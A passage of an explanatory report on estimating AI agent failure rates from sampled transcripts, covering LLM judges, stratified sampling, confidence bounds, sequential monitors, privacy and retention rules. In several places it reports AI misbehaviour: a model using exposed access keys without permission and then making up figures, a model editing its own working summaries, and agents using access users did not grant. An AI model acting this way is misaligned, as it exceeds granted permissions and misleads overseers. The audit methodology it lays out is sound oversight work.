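The judge can also help decide which transcripts people read. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026) studied this in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, for trials in which a language model scores essays and people score some of them. Their rule resembles Neyman allocation, but each stratum gets human labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of the judge's errors (human label − judge's label), rather than of the outcomes. If the judge is always wrong by the same amount in a stratum, a few human labels are enough to find the correction.

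Mozer and colleagues show that stratifying helps most when the judge's average error differs between strata, whether or not the average outcome does. Researchers may define the strata after seeing the judge's labels, but not after seeing the human labels.

One option is to stratify by the judge's own label. Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, estimated how well language models agree with people about which documents are relevant to a search. A model's label predicted its errors better than the probability it computed internally for that label. Stratifying by label reduced the number of human labels needed by up to 85% compared with simple random sampling. However, the procedure stops as soon as a textbook interval is narrow enough. If a judge is rarely wrong, the first few human labels may all agree with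 it, which would make the interval almost zero width and could stop the procedure far too early.

The next table compares ways to use 3,000 human labels for the invented product when the judge has labelled every session and the true rate is 0.2%.

| Use of the 3,000 human labels | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.29 |
| PPI | 0.26 |
| Human labels alone, simple random sample | 0.16 |
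| PPI++ | 0.14 |
| Flagged and unflagged strata, proportional allocation | 0.14 |
| Flagged and unflagged strata, 525 and 2,475 labels | 0.06 |

PPI++ and proportional stratification have the same margin because they use the same information. Once the reviewer has separated flagged from unflagged transcripts, the judge's label is constant within each stratum, so it can't be used to correct the estimate any further.

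Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found much the same in real data. They used three sets of human preferences between model answers, and human checks of whether 19 question-answering systems supported their answers with evidence. In each case they treated only a quarter of the human labels as available. Without dividing the items into ten groups by the judge's score, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher in the preference data. Once the items were grouped, the best possible fixed correction reduced the error by only a further 1.0% to 5.3%. When a correction is compared with simple random sampling, its apparent gain may therefore be one that stratifying would have produced anyway.

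Assigning more human labels to the items the judge is unsure about was riskier. It cut the error roughly in half for one question-answering system but increased it by 72% for another. For the second system, the judge was almost certain about the answers in its top-scoring group, so the rule reduced that group's labels from 25 to 5. However, people rejected 23% of the answers in that group. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score groups and a plain weighted average of the human labels.

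That advice suits common outcomes better than rare failures. In the invented product, proportional allocation would send only 20 labels to the sessions the judge flagged, and moving 505 more there reduces the margin from 0.14 to 0.06 percentage points. But the smaller margin is an average over many samples and is a poor guide to any one of them. About 61% of the time, the 2,475 unflagged transcripts would contain no failures. Adding exact bounds for the two strata would then give an upper bound of about 0.35% on the overall rate, only slightly below the 0.39% from a simple random sample of 3,000 with 6 failures.

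### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

With few human labels, the estimated sensitivity and false-positive rate can be implausible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts both to ranges that the human labels support. Within those ranges, the method finds the combination of failure rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate that makes all the human and judge labels most probable. A stratified version does this separately for groups of items with similar judge confidence.

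On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe model replies, the basic method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. The stratified version reduced it by up to about 30%, and its gains were largest when human labels were scarcest.

This method is better suited to estimating a failure rate than to proving that it is low. Shen and colleagues set the limits with 75% intervals, which are deliberately narrow and so will often exclude the true value. For 2 false positives in 400, the interval is about 0.3% to 1.2%. If a limit is wrong, the estimate is biased, and their analysis of fixed error rates shows that collecting more data doesn't remove the bias and that the false-positive rate matters most when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.2%, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate shifts the estimate about 500 times as much as an equal error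 in the assumed sensitivity.

### When people find no failures

PPI intervals are reliable only in large samples, and they can fail completely in a small stratum. Suppose the judge flags 14 of the 2,000 unattended-sensitive sessions, or 0.7%. People read 40 of the sessions, chosen at random, and find no failures. The judge flagged none of those 40 either, so the correction and its estimated variance are both zero. PPI then gives a failure rate of exactly 0.7% with a zero-width interval, even though 40 transcripts are too few to show that the judge makes no errors.

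If the judge had flagged one of the 40 by mistake, the correction would be −2.5 percentage points and the estimated failure rate would be −1.8%. PPI++ doesn't solve this, because when people find no failures, the human labels don't vary and the best λ appears to be zero. The method then ignores the judge and gives the textbook interval of 0% to 0%.

The Rogan–Gladen correction also requires failures in the checked set, because the judge's sensitivity, the share of failures it catches, can't be calculated without them. The interval formula by Lee and colleagues adds one caught and one missed failure to that set, so when the set contains no real failures, the formula uses a sensitivity of 50% regardless of the judge's true sensitivity.

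Even when the sample contains failures, too few labels can make an interval too narrow. Liu and colleagues found that for one question-answering system, 95% intervals based on 100 labels contained the true value only 85.5% of the time. In another design, which used early labels to decide where to collect more, the variance estimates were right on average because a few very large ones offset most of the others, which were too low. The median estimate was 55% to 75% of the true variance.

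The exact bound from the human labels still holds in all these cases. For 0 failures in 40 transcripts it is 7.2%, whatever the judge flagged. In a small stratum, the judge is more useful for finding sessions to review closely. People can read all 14 flagged sessions in addition to the random 40, but finding no failures among the 14 would not lower the bound.

### Judges that have to name a problem

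The wording of the judge's question can create false positives. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (August 2026) includes guidance on this for outside researchers who used its system for studying conversations. In that system, Claude answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation. If a question asks for a problem and allows no other answer, Claude will find one, however small, even when the assistant behaved well. The results then exaggerate how often and how badly things go wrong.

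If an auditor asks the judge "What did the agent do wrong in this session?", the judge may name a problem in every session. If it does, its sensitivity and false-positive rate are both 100%. The Rogan–Gladen formula then divides by zero, because the judge's labels contain no information about which sessions failed.

Anthropic recommends giving the judge an explicit option such as "nothing notable" or "n/a". Alternatively, a separate classifier can first pick out the conversations with a problem, and the judge then describes only those. Anthropic doesn't report how much either measure reduces false positives, so an auditor would still need to check this.

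The system can also exaggerate problems when it groups similar answers and names the groups. Its instructions slightly favour names that clearly describe harm, and Claude tends to err towards naming an issue. It may put agreement with a user under "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer without caveats under "overconfidence". Anthropic therefore advises against using group sizes to measure how common a behaviour is, and recommends a classifier with fixed categories instead.

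A judge's published accuracy may also come from an easier task. When Anthropic first checked the system by hand, about 3% of conversations had been assigned to a group that did not clearly describe them. That check covered only conversation topics, and Anthropic warns against citing the figure for questions about the model's behaviour, which the original study did not validate.

### How Pinterest checks its judge

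Pinterest uses a language model to label the items it samples. According to Dobi and colleagues, the model and its prompt must first reach a minimum quality on a *gold set* of items that policy experts have labelled. After launch, people label a random subset of each day's items. Pinterest also retests the judge periodically on new gold sets, because the policy, the content or the model may have changed. It stores the versions of the model, prompt and policy with every label, so staff can trace a sudden shift in the measured rate to a change in the judge.

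On the gold sets, the judge's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy, and its F1 score was within about 0.5% of theirs. These results suggest that the judge is generally capable, but they don't establish its false-positive rate in ordinary traffic. If 0.2% of transcripts contain violations, a judge that never flags anything is 99.8% accurate. That judge would have a poor F1 score, but F1 depends on how common violations are in the gold set. When the set contains many violations, a judge can have a high F1 score even if its false positives would make up most of the estimated violation rate in ordinary traffic.

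Dobi and colleagues describe the Rogan–Gladen correction as an option, but in production Pinterest prefers to keep the main metric simple and monitor the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate over time. This works well for detecting changes, because a stable judge adds roughly the same error each week. A developer comparing a rate with a fixed threshold can't rely on this, because a constant error of half a percentage point may decide whether the system passes. The people who check each day's items already produce the labels that PPI needs, although the analyst would have to weight them to correct for the oversampling of risky content.

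## How are the intervals compared with a threshold?

A developer who has fixed a threshold of 1% in advance can compare it with two one-sided 95% bounds for each stratum. There are three possible outcomes:

- *Shown below*: the upper bound is under 1%.
- *Shown above*: the lower bound is over 1%.
- *Undetermined*: 1% lies between the two bounds.

Each bound has a 5% chance of error, and the chance of a wrong verdict on a stratum is also at most 5%. The two chances don't add up to 10% because a true rate under 1% can only be wrongly shown to be above 1%, and a true rate over 1% can only be wrongly shown to be below it. Taken together as a range, the two bounds have only 90% confidence, and a report should label them that way.

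*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar rule to how often a model's answers to a given prompt contain invented facts. Its method keeps drawing answers until the upper bound falls to the limit or the lower bound rises above it. A reviewer with a fixed budget can't keep drawing, so some strata will stay undetermined.

### The results for the invented product

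Suppose the developer of the hypothetical product reads the 3,000 transcripts planned earlier, including at least 300 from each stratum, and finds 21 failures. The table shows intervals calculated with the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method.

| Stratum (invented example) | Failures | Sample rate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Compared with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved-routine | 2 of 1,140 | 0.18% | 0.03% | 0.55% | Shown below |
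| Approved-sensitive | 1 of 372 | 0.27% | 0.01% | 1.27% | Undetermined |
| Auto-approved-routine | 2 of 516 | 0.39% | 0.07% | 1.22% | Undetermined |
| Auto-approved-sensitive | 3 of 324 | 0.93% | 0.25% | 2.38% | Undetermined |
| Unattended-routine | 4 of 346 | 1.16% | 0.40% | 2.63% | Undetermined |
| Unattended-sensitive | 9 of 302 | 2.98% | 1.56% | 5.14% | Shown above |

Approved-sensitive and auto-approved-routine have observed failure rates well below 1%, but their samples are slightly too small to pass. Approved-sensitive has one failure in 372 transcripts, and a stratum with one failure needs 473. Auto-approved-routine has two failures in 516 transcripts and needs 628. The developer could have foreseen this, because a sample of 372 passes only if it contains no failures, which happens only 33% of the time even when the true failure rate is 0.3%.

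Reading more transcripts would probably not settle the other two undetermined strata, because their sample rates are so close to the threshold. If the true rate in auto-approved-sensitive sessions is 0.93%, having a 90% chance of showing that it is below 1% would require reading most of the stratum's 20,000 sessions.

The estimated failure rate for all traffic is 0.28%, or about 2,770 failing sessions in the million. The unweighted share of failures in the sample is 21 / 3,000 = 0.70%, which is two and a half times as high. The difference comes from the last three strata in the table, which make up 6% of the traffic but 32% of the sample, and contain 16 of the 21 failures. The unweighted share would change if the developer divided the budget differently, even if the agent behaved the same.

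The overall rate is also less than a tenth of the rate in unattended-sensitive sessions, which make up 0.2% of the traffic. With the Korn–Graubard adjustment, the one-sided upper bound on the overall rate is 0.52%. An auditor who looked only at this bound would pass an agent that fails in about 3% of its most dangerous sessions.

Even the overall result depends on the method. Adding up exact bounds for the six strata, which guarantees coverage, gives an upper bound of 1.1%. The developer therefore has to choose the method before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick whichever one gives the answer they want.

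### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines what the developer may do about an undetermined stratum. If the developer has to show that every stratum is below the threshold, an undetermined stratum has not passed, and five of the six strata in the example fail. If a critic has to show that a stratum is above the threshold, an undetermined stratum is acceptable, and only unattended-sensitive sessions are a problem.

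The burden of proof also affects how much the developer wants to read. Suppose the true failure rate in unattended-sensitive sessions is 3%. With a sample of 6 transcripts, showing that the rate is above 1% takes at least two failures, which happens only 1.2% of the time. With a sample of 302, it takes at least seven, which happens about 80% of the time. A developer who controls the sample can therefore avoid a bad result by reading very little if the critic bears the burden. Putting the burden on the developer gives them a reason to read more, because a small sample can't pass.

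A sensible compromise is to let the burden of proof depend on the possible harm. The developer could have to prove safety in the three sensitive strata, while routine strata stay in operation unless the evidence shows that they exceed the threshold. In the example, approved-sensitive and auto-approved-sensitive sessions would need restrictions or a new, larger sample, and the two undetermined routine strata could continue. This rule and a deadline for resolving undetermined strata have to be written down before sampling begins, because otherwise an undetermined stratum can stay in operation indefinitely.

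### Claims about several strata at once

If each stratum has a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one does grows with the number of strata. If all six strata had true failure rates of exactly 1% and each had a 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 26% of the time. A developer who publishes a list of strata that passed therefore needs a stricter calculation for each one.

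*Bonferroni's correction* divides the permitted error by the number of claims, as Williams and colleagues did for their ten possible new failure types. With six strata, each gets 5% / 6 = 0.83%. The number of clean transcripts needed to pass rises from 299 to 477:

*n* = ln 0.00833 / ln 0.99 = 476.4, rounded up to 477

Six samples of 477 add up to 2,862 transcripts, which fits the budget of 3,000. Allowing one failure in each stratum would take about 680 transcripts per stratum, or over 4,000 in total.

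The correction also produces a *confidence band*, a set of bounds that all hold at once with 95% confidence. The upper bounds, in table order, become 0.76%, 1.83%, 1.66%, 3.14%, 3.39% and 6.2%. The lower bound for unattended-sensitive sessions falls from 1.56% to 1.14%. No verdict changes. Approved-routine is still shown to be below the threshold and unattended-sensitive above it.

*Holm's procedure* gives the same protection against false passes but can pass more strata. For each stratum, the reviewer calculates the chance of finding so few failures if the true rate were exactly 1%. They then work through the strata from the smallest chance to the largest:

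1. The smallest chance must be at most 5% / 6.
2. The next must be at most 5% / 5, then 5% / 4, and so on up to 5%.
3. The reviewer stops at the first stratum that misses its limit. That stratum and all the later ones don't pass.

The limits can become less strict because, if the first pass was correct, only five strata could still pass by mistake. If all six samples are clean, Holm's procedure requires 477, 459, 437, 408, 368 and 299 transcripts, or 2,448 in total, which is 414 fewer than Bonferroni's correction.

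In the example, the chance is 0.08% for approved-routine, which passes. The next smallest is 11% for auto-approved-routine, far above its limit of 1%, so Holm's procedure stops there and approved-routine is again the only stratum that passes. Bonferroni's correction is easier to report because it gives a bound for every stratum, while Holm's procedure mainly gives a list of the strata that pass.

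#### When every stratum has to pass

The developer doesn't need to correct for false passes if it is making one decision, such as whether to release the agent, and will release it only if all the strata pass. Suppose the true rate in one stratum is above 1%. The developer can wrongly release the agent only if that stratum passes its own test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The other five tests can only make a wrong release less likely. Statisticians call this *intersection-union testing*, and it requires only 299 clean transcripts per stratum.

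The method protects against releasing a bad system, but with samples this small even a good system will rarely pass all six tests. The tests also still need a correction for false alarms. If one stratum shown above the threshold is enough to stop a release, testing six strata makes a false alarm more likely than testing one.

The exemption also ends as soon as the developer acts on individual results. For example, if the developer releases the agent only for the strata that passed, each pass is a separate claim, and the requirement goes back up to 477.

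### Checking the same deployment every week

The bounds so far assume that the reviewer looks at the results once, at a sample size chosen in advance. Developers who monitor a live system check the results repeatedly, which increases the chance that at least one of the bounds will be wrong.

Medical researchers calculated the size of this problem for clinical trials decades ago. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives figures for a trial in which researchers repeatedly compare two equally good treatments as patients join, using a 5% test each time. The chance of at least one false finding is 8% with two tests, 14% with five, 25% with 20 and 32% with 50. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* reports a simulation showing that a researcher who never stops testing will inevitably get a false finding.

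These percentages are for accumulating data, where each look reuses the earlier results. The chance of at least one false alarm is higher when each week's test uses a separate sample. If the true rate is exactly at the threshold and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 46% after 12 weeks and 93% after a year.

The problem also affects comparisons between models. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated checking a leaderboard of six equally accurate models 200 times as results arrived. Standard ranking methods with a stated error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

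#### Bounds that hold at every look

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value together with the stated confidence. A reviewer can therefore check it after every transcript and stop whenever they like. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version that adds and subtracts this margin from the average after *n* observations:

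margin = √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2*n*), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²*n*²)

Here δ is the total permitted error, such as 5%, and δₙ is the part allotted to look *n*. The parts shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds δ, however long the reviewer continues.

This version is far too wide for rare failures. After 300 clean transcripts, the upper bound is 16%, and it would take about 139,000 clean transcripts to bring it below 1%. The repeated looks account for only part of the width, since the same type of bound would still be 7.8% for a single look. The formula works for any measurement between 0 and 1, so it doesn't account for how little results vary when failures are rare.

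Khosravi and Huo use a more efficient approach, in which the evidence is the wealth of an imaginary gambler. They use it to compare models, but it can be adapted to a 1% threshold. Suppose the gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the failure rate is 0.1% rather than 1%:

1. Each clean transcript multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.009.
2. Each failure multiplies it by 0.001 / 0.01, or 0.1.
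3. The stratum passes if the wealth ever reaches 20.

If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.999 / 0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. At higher rates, the gambler loses money on average. In either case, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to 1 in 20, or 5%, no matter how often the reviewer checks.

| Failures found | Transcripts needed with one planned look | Transcripts needed with unlimited looks |
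|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 |

The number of extra units needed is modest for a sample with no failures and grows with each failure. It also depends on the gambler's bet, which the developer has to fix in advance. In the example, approved-routine would reach about 297 units and pass. Approved-sensitive would have only about 3 units, but the reviewer could keep reading without invalidating the result, which the ordinary bound doesn't allow.

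The method is also easy to combine with Bonferroni's correction. For six strata, the gambler's wealth in each has to reach 6 × 20 = 120, which takes 530 clean transcripts instead of 477. Khosravi and Huo improve on Bonferroni's correction in some cases because rankings are logically linked (if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C). Failure rates in different strata have no such links, so there is less room for improvement.

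#### Monitors that raise an alarm

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a similar method for monitoring deployed models. The monitor calculates a lower bound on the model's error rate that stays valid no matter how often it is checked. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds the error rate measured before deployment by more than a preset tolerance. It can also use a fixed threshold, such as accuracy below 80%. The monitor is designed to ignore harmless changes in traffic, because retraining the model after every change wastes a lot of money.

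This monitor needs a correct label for every observation it uses. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the human labelling by combining a judge's labels with a few human labels, as in prediction-powered inference. The limit on false alarms holds however inaccurate the judge's labels are, but people still have to label some observations in every round.

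Both monitors use the lower bound, so the burden of proof is on whoever claims that the system has become worse. If there has been no alarm, the rate may be below the threshold or the monitor may not have enough data. A developer who wants to claim that a stratum is safe also needs the upper bound.

The delay before an alarm can be long. In glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a judge labels 100 simulated conversations a week, people check 20 of them, and the threshold for invented facts is 30%. When the true rate stayed at 28% for 50 weeks, ordinary weekly intervals produced four false alarms and the monitor produced none. In a second simulation, the true rate began to rise after week 15. The ordinary intervals produced their first alarm in week 10, before the rise, and the monitor produced its first in week 38, when the true rate was about 55%. The monitor ran at 70% confidence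 and would probably have taken longer at 95%.

### When the failure rate changes during a deployment

Much of that delay occurs because, when the failure rate changes over time, the bounds of Podkopaev and Ramdas apply to the average rate since monitoring began, not to the current rate. In glide's example, the average over the first 38 weeks was only about 36%.

Suppose an agent's failure rate is 0.2% for 20 weeks and then jumps to 2%. The running average doesn't reach 1% until 16 weeks after the jump, so even a monitor with perfect information would raise no alarm until then. Starting a new sequence every month would detect the change sooner, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm and leaves less data to work with. The gambler's method also assumes a constant failure rate, although Podkopaev and Ramdas describe other bounds that don't.

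Real failure rates change. In the OpenAI deployment study, the typical failure category varied more within a deployment than between adjacent ones. But Williams and colleagues found that this pattern reversed above the 75th percentile, so the largest changes came with new models. Their comparison uses weekly rates and leaves out GPT-5.4 because the data covered too little of that model's time in use.

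Chance may explain some of the variation within a deployment, in addition to changes in the system's instructions and settings. The GPT-5.1 data contain about 50,000 conversations a week, and self-harm failures occurred at 5.5 per 100,000, so an average week would have fewer than three failures. If one week had one failure and another had five, the rate would appear to have changed fivefold even if the true rate stayed the same.

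Reviewers should spread each month's sample over the whole month, since any one week may be unusual. They should also check when the failures occurred, because a monthly average can hide a bad week. If an agent fails in 0.3% of sessions for three weeks and 2.5% in the fourth, the average is 0.85%, which is below the threshold.

Evidence collected on one model no longer counts once the model changes. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) points out that existing monitors are valid only for one fixed model, but operators often change the system in response to the failures they observe. It proposes choosing the new configuration, calibrating it on new data and only then resuming monitoring, splitting the permitted false alarms between calibration and monitoring. For an agent, this would mean restarting the transcript count after any substantial change to the model, its tools or its instructions.

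### What a report should contain

Readers can check a verdict only if they know how the reviewer reached it. The table below lists what each stratum's entry should contain, with an example for the invented product and the closest equivalent in the OpenAI deployment study.

| Item | Unattended-sensitive (invented) | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Agent uses access the user did not grant | Short description of each of 20 categories |
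| Unit and dates | Sessions, 1–30 June | Turns, 12–26 March 2026 for GPT-5.4 |
| Frame | 2,000 of 2,000 sessions available | List of excluded traffic |
| Counts | 302 read, 9 failures | Rates per 100,000 turns and approximate sample sizes |
| Uncertainty | 1.56% and 5.14%, each a one-sided 95% bound | Error bars of one standard error |
| Labels | Two human reviewers, no judge | GPT-5 Thinking, high reasoning effort |
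| Looks and corrections | One planned look, no correction for six strata | Hypotheses and tests registered in advance |
| Threshold and outcome | 1%, shown above | No acceptance threshold |

If a judge supplied the labels, the entry should also give the model and prompt versions and the judge's measured error rates. A separate row should give the weighted rate for all traffic. The table should include undetermined strata, since a reader who sees only the passes can't tell how many strata the reviewer checked.

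Williams and colleagues publish most of these items, which makes their study a good model for other developers. Its main weakness for an audit is the lack of separate rates by autonomy or possible harm. The error bars are also easy to misread, because a range of one standard error on each side contains the true value only about 68% of the time. If the sample contained 700,000 turns, GPT-5.4's rate of 4.6 extremism failures per 100,000 turns would have a one-standard-error range of about 3.8 to 5.4 and a 95% interval of 3.1 to 6.5.

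OpenAI also publishes individual cases, and on 16 September 2026 it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, any employee can flag a case for investigation, and a published report covers what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour. In one case, a model looking for earnings figures used exposed access keys without permission, then made up the figures when it couldn't find them.

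These reports can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had defined and that a small random sample would probably miss, but they can't be compared with a threshold because a count of cases doesn't give a rate. OpenAI found 27 instances of a model editing the summaries it used to continue its work, which would be a rate of 2.7% in 1,000 sessions but 0.00027% in 10 million. OpenAI warns that the reports are not evidence of how often misalignment occurs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour*.

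The closest thing to a threshold in the deployment study is its detection limit of about 0.003% for new types of misalignment. Williams and colleagues don't claim that a lower rate would be acceptable or a higher one unacceptable, and they set no maximum failure rate for any of the study's 20 categories. Other developers may have set such limits, publicly or internally, but an outside reader of this study has to supply their own threshold. Choosing it after seeing the published rates would weaken the comparison, because the reader could then choose one that almost any result would pass.

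## How do privacy and retention rules limit the sample?

In the invented product, the developer could draw from all 2,000 unattended-sensitive sessions, but few real developers can do that. Some users don't let the developer use their conversations, business contracts often prevent access to customers' data, and old transcripts may no longer exist.

In the OpenAI deployment study, Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex, OpenAI employees, and users who had not allowed such use of their data. They also excluded every conversation with an attached file because their software could not process those. They state that their failure rates best represent the traffic that remained.

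The slice covers a good deal of ordinary chat, but unattended agents probably run mostly through the API, Codex and business accounts. The team did run a separate test on about 120,000 Codex sessions, all from OpenAI employees and all sessions for which the team had the complete state of the code. Anthropic applied a similar restriction in a 2026 pilot with outside researchers, which included consumer accounts but no Team, Enterprise or API customers.

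How much a gap matters depends on why the conversations are missing. Better software would recover the conversations with attachments, and there is no obvious reason to expect the agent to behave much worse in them. People may open temporary chats because the subject is sensitive, so those conversations could differ from the rest in ways that matter to an audit.

### The worst case for missing sessions

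Suppose contracts prevent the developer from reading 1,500 of the 2,000 unattended-sensitive sessions, which leaves a sampling frame of 500. The reviewer draws 302 of these and, unlike in the previous section, finds no failures. If 3 of the 500 sessions were failures, the chance that all three were among the 198 sessions not drawn would be 198/500 × 197/499 × 196/498, or 6.2%. With 4 failures, the chance of missing them all would be 2.4%, which is below 5%, so at 95% confidence at most 3 of the 500 sessions (0.6%) are failures.

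The sample contains no information about the other 1,500 sessions. Without assumptions about them, all could be failures, and the upper bound for the whole stratum is 1,503 of 2,000, or 75%. Even if the reviewer read all 500 available transcripts and found no failures, the bound would fall only to 1,500.

Assumptions about the missing sessions lower the bound, some far more than others.

| Assumption about the 1,500 missing sessions | Most failing sessions in the stratum | Upper bound |
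|---|---|---|
| None | 1,503 | 75% |
| At most 150 of them can be failures | 153 | 7.7% |
| They fail at most ten times as often as the available ones | 93 | 4.7% |
| They fail at most twice as often as the available ones | 21 | 1.05% |
| They are missing purely at random | 18 | 0.90% |

If the sessions are missing at random, the 302 transcripts are a random sample of all 2,000, and the bound from the earlier section applies. This assumption is justified if a logging fault dropped sessions at random, but not if the sessions are missing because of a contract that particular customers negotiated.

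A limit on the ratio of the two failure rates is easier to defend, and the developer can calculate how large the ratio can get before the conclusion changes. There are three missing sessions for every available one, so if the missing ones fail *k* times as often, the stratum contains at most 3 + 9*k* failures. The total stays below 20, and the rate below 1%, only if *k* is less than about 1.9. In the invented results, the sample rates of the six strata differed by a factor of 17, so two groups of customers could easily differ by a factor of two, which is enough to exceed this limit.

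The limit of 150 could come from the product's counters. Suppose the developer counts a session as a failure if it contains an irreversible command that the user did not authorise. If the system counts irreversible commands without storing any text, and only 150 of the missing sessions contained one, at most 150 of them can be failures.

A sample from the missing sessions is better than any of these assumptions. The customers could review 299 randomly chosen sessions on their own servers and send back only the number read and the number of failures. If none of the 299 contained a failure, and each of the two groups were assigned half of the 5% error, the bounds would be 3 of the 500 and 16 of the 1,500. Together that is 19 of 2,000, or 0.95%, just below the threshold. The developer would have to trust the customers to draw sessions at random and use the same definition of failure.

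The 1,500 sessions are 0.15% of the invented product's traffic, so they could add at most 0.15 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Exclusions as broad as OpenAI's could add much more. If 30% of all traffic is outside the sampling frame, no upper bound on the overall failure rate can be below 30% without an assumption about the missing traffic.

### What deletion does to a sample

Transcripts also leave the sampling frame as they age. News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers suing OpenAI, say in a court filing that the company keeps ChatGPT logs in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. OpenAI's lawyers told the court in May 2026 that the 30-day period applies even to material marked for deletion.

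If a product deletes every transcript after 30 days, a monthly sample has to start during the month. If the reviewer draws June's sample on 10 July, the sessions from 1 to 9 June, 30% of the month, are already gone, and the sample would miss any problem that occurred only in the first week. Drawing about ten unattended-sensitive sessions a day would avoid this, provided the developer is allowed to keep the sampled transcripts until someone has read them.

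Users can also delete a session after the reviewer has drawn it. Drawing a replacement hides the loss and assumes that deleted sessions resemble the others, but people may well be more likely to delete a session in which something went wrong. With 302 transcripts, all clean, the upper bound is 0.99%. If one of the 302 is deleted before anyone reads it and the reviewer cautiously counts it as a failure, the bound rises to about 1.6%. If 30 are deleted, it rises to 13%. A single deletion can make a plan with no spare transcripts miss its target, so the reviewer should read quickly and report how many were lost.

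Deletion also prevents relabelling. Suppose the developer discovers in September that the judge has overlooked one kind of failure since spring. A corrected judge can label September's transcripts, but June's no longer exist, so nobody can tell whether the agent has improved since June. The developer can protect against this by running the old and new judges on the same transcripts whenever the judge changes, before deleting them. An auditor arriving in September can check the arithmetic behind June's results but not the labels.

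A short record of each sampled session can outlive the transcript and preserve much of its statistical value.

| What to keep | What it allows later |
|---|---|
| Stratum and chance of selection | Recalculating the weighted rates |
| Human label and judge's label | Recounting failures and correcting for the judge's errors |
| Versions of the agent, the judge, its prompt and the failure definition | Separating a change in the agent from a change in measurement |
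| Counts from the checks of the judge's accuracy | Putting an interval around its error rates |
| A random code for the account | Allowing for several sessions from one customer |
| Reason for any missing transcript | Calculating a worst-case bound |

These records can't help anyone discover a new kind of failure, because that requires the text. If a developer keeps only the transcripts labelled as failures, of which the invented product has 21, a later reviewer could find false alarms or apply a narrower definition of failure. The reviewer would also need transcripts labelled as clean to look for missed failures, so the developer should keep a random share of these if the rules allow it.

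### Data protection and the AI Act

Two principles in Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limit an audit of transcripts. *Data minimisation* restricts personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. *Storage limitation* allows a company to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. Neither principle sets a specific limit on the number of transcripts or days.

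A sample-size calculation therefore helps justify the sample legally as well as statistically. A developer who can explain why a 1% threshold takes 299 clean transcripts has a reason to read about 300 in a stratum and not to read all 20,000 sessions in a larger one. The regulation permits longer storage for statistical and research purposes if there are safeguards, but a company's audit of its own product may not qualify.

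The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. For its pilot, Anthropic adopted three criteria from draft guidelines on anonymisation by the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's data-protection regulators. Under these criteria, no combination of attributes must be unique to one person, it must be impossible to match the data to information about the same person elsewhere, and the data must not support a specific conclusion about an individual.

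The per-session records described above could easily fail the first criterion. If only nine sampled sessions in a stratum contain failures, the date, agent version and account code may well single out one customer. Removing the account code would improve privacy but make it impossible to adjust for clustering. A developer can reduce this conflict by calculating the effective sample size before deleting the codes, then keeping only that number.

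The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires companies to keep records. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use such systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 72 also requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime.

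These duties don't guarantee an auditor six months of transcripts. They cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, and many coding agents will fall outside that class. The Act describes the logs as records of events and doesn't explicitly require the full text of each session. A company might keep the time and type of every tool call for six months but the messages for only 30 days. For sessions older than 30 days, its auditor could then reconstruct the strata and their sizes but couldn't judge whether the agent had misbehaved.

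The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. According to The National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

### Small groups in Anthropic's pilot

Privacy rules often hide results for small groups, because a figure about a few people can reveal something about each of them. Outside researchers' results can be subject to privacy review, as in Anthropic's pilot, which began in February 2026. The partners were a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each chose its own research questions, and Anthropic could review the results only for user privacy, information that would help people break its rules, confidential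 company information, and accuracy.

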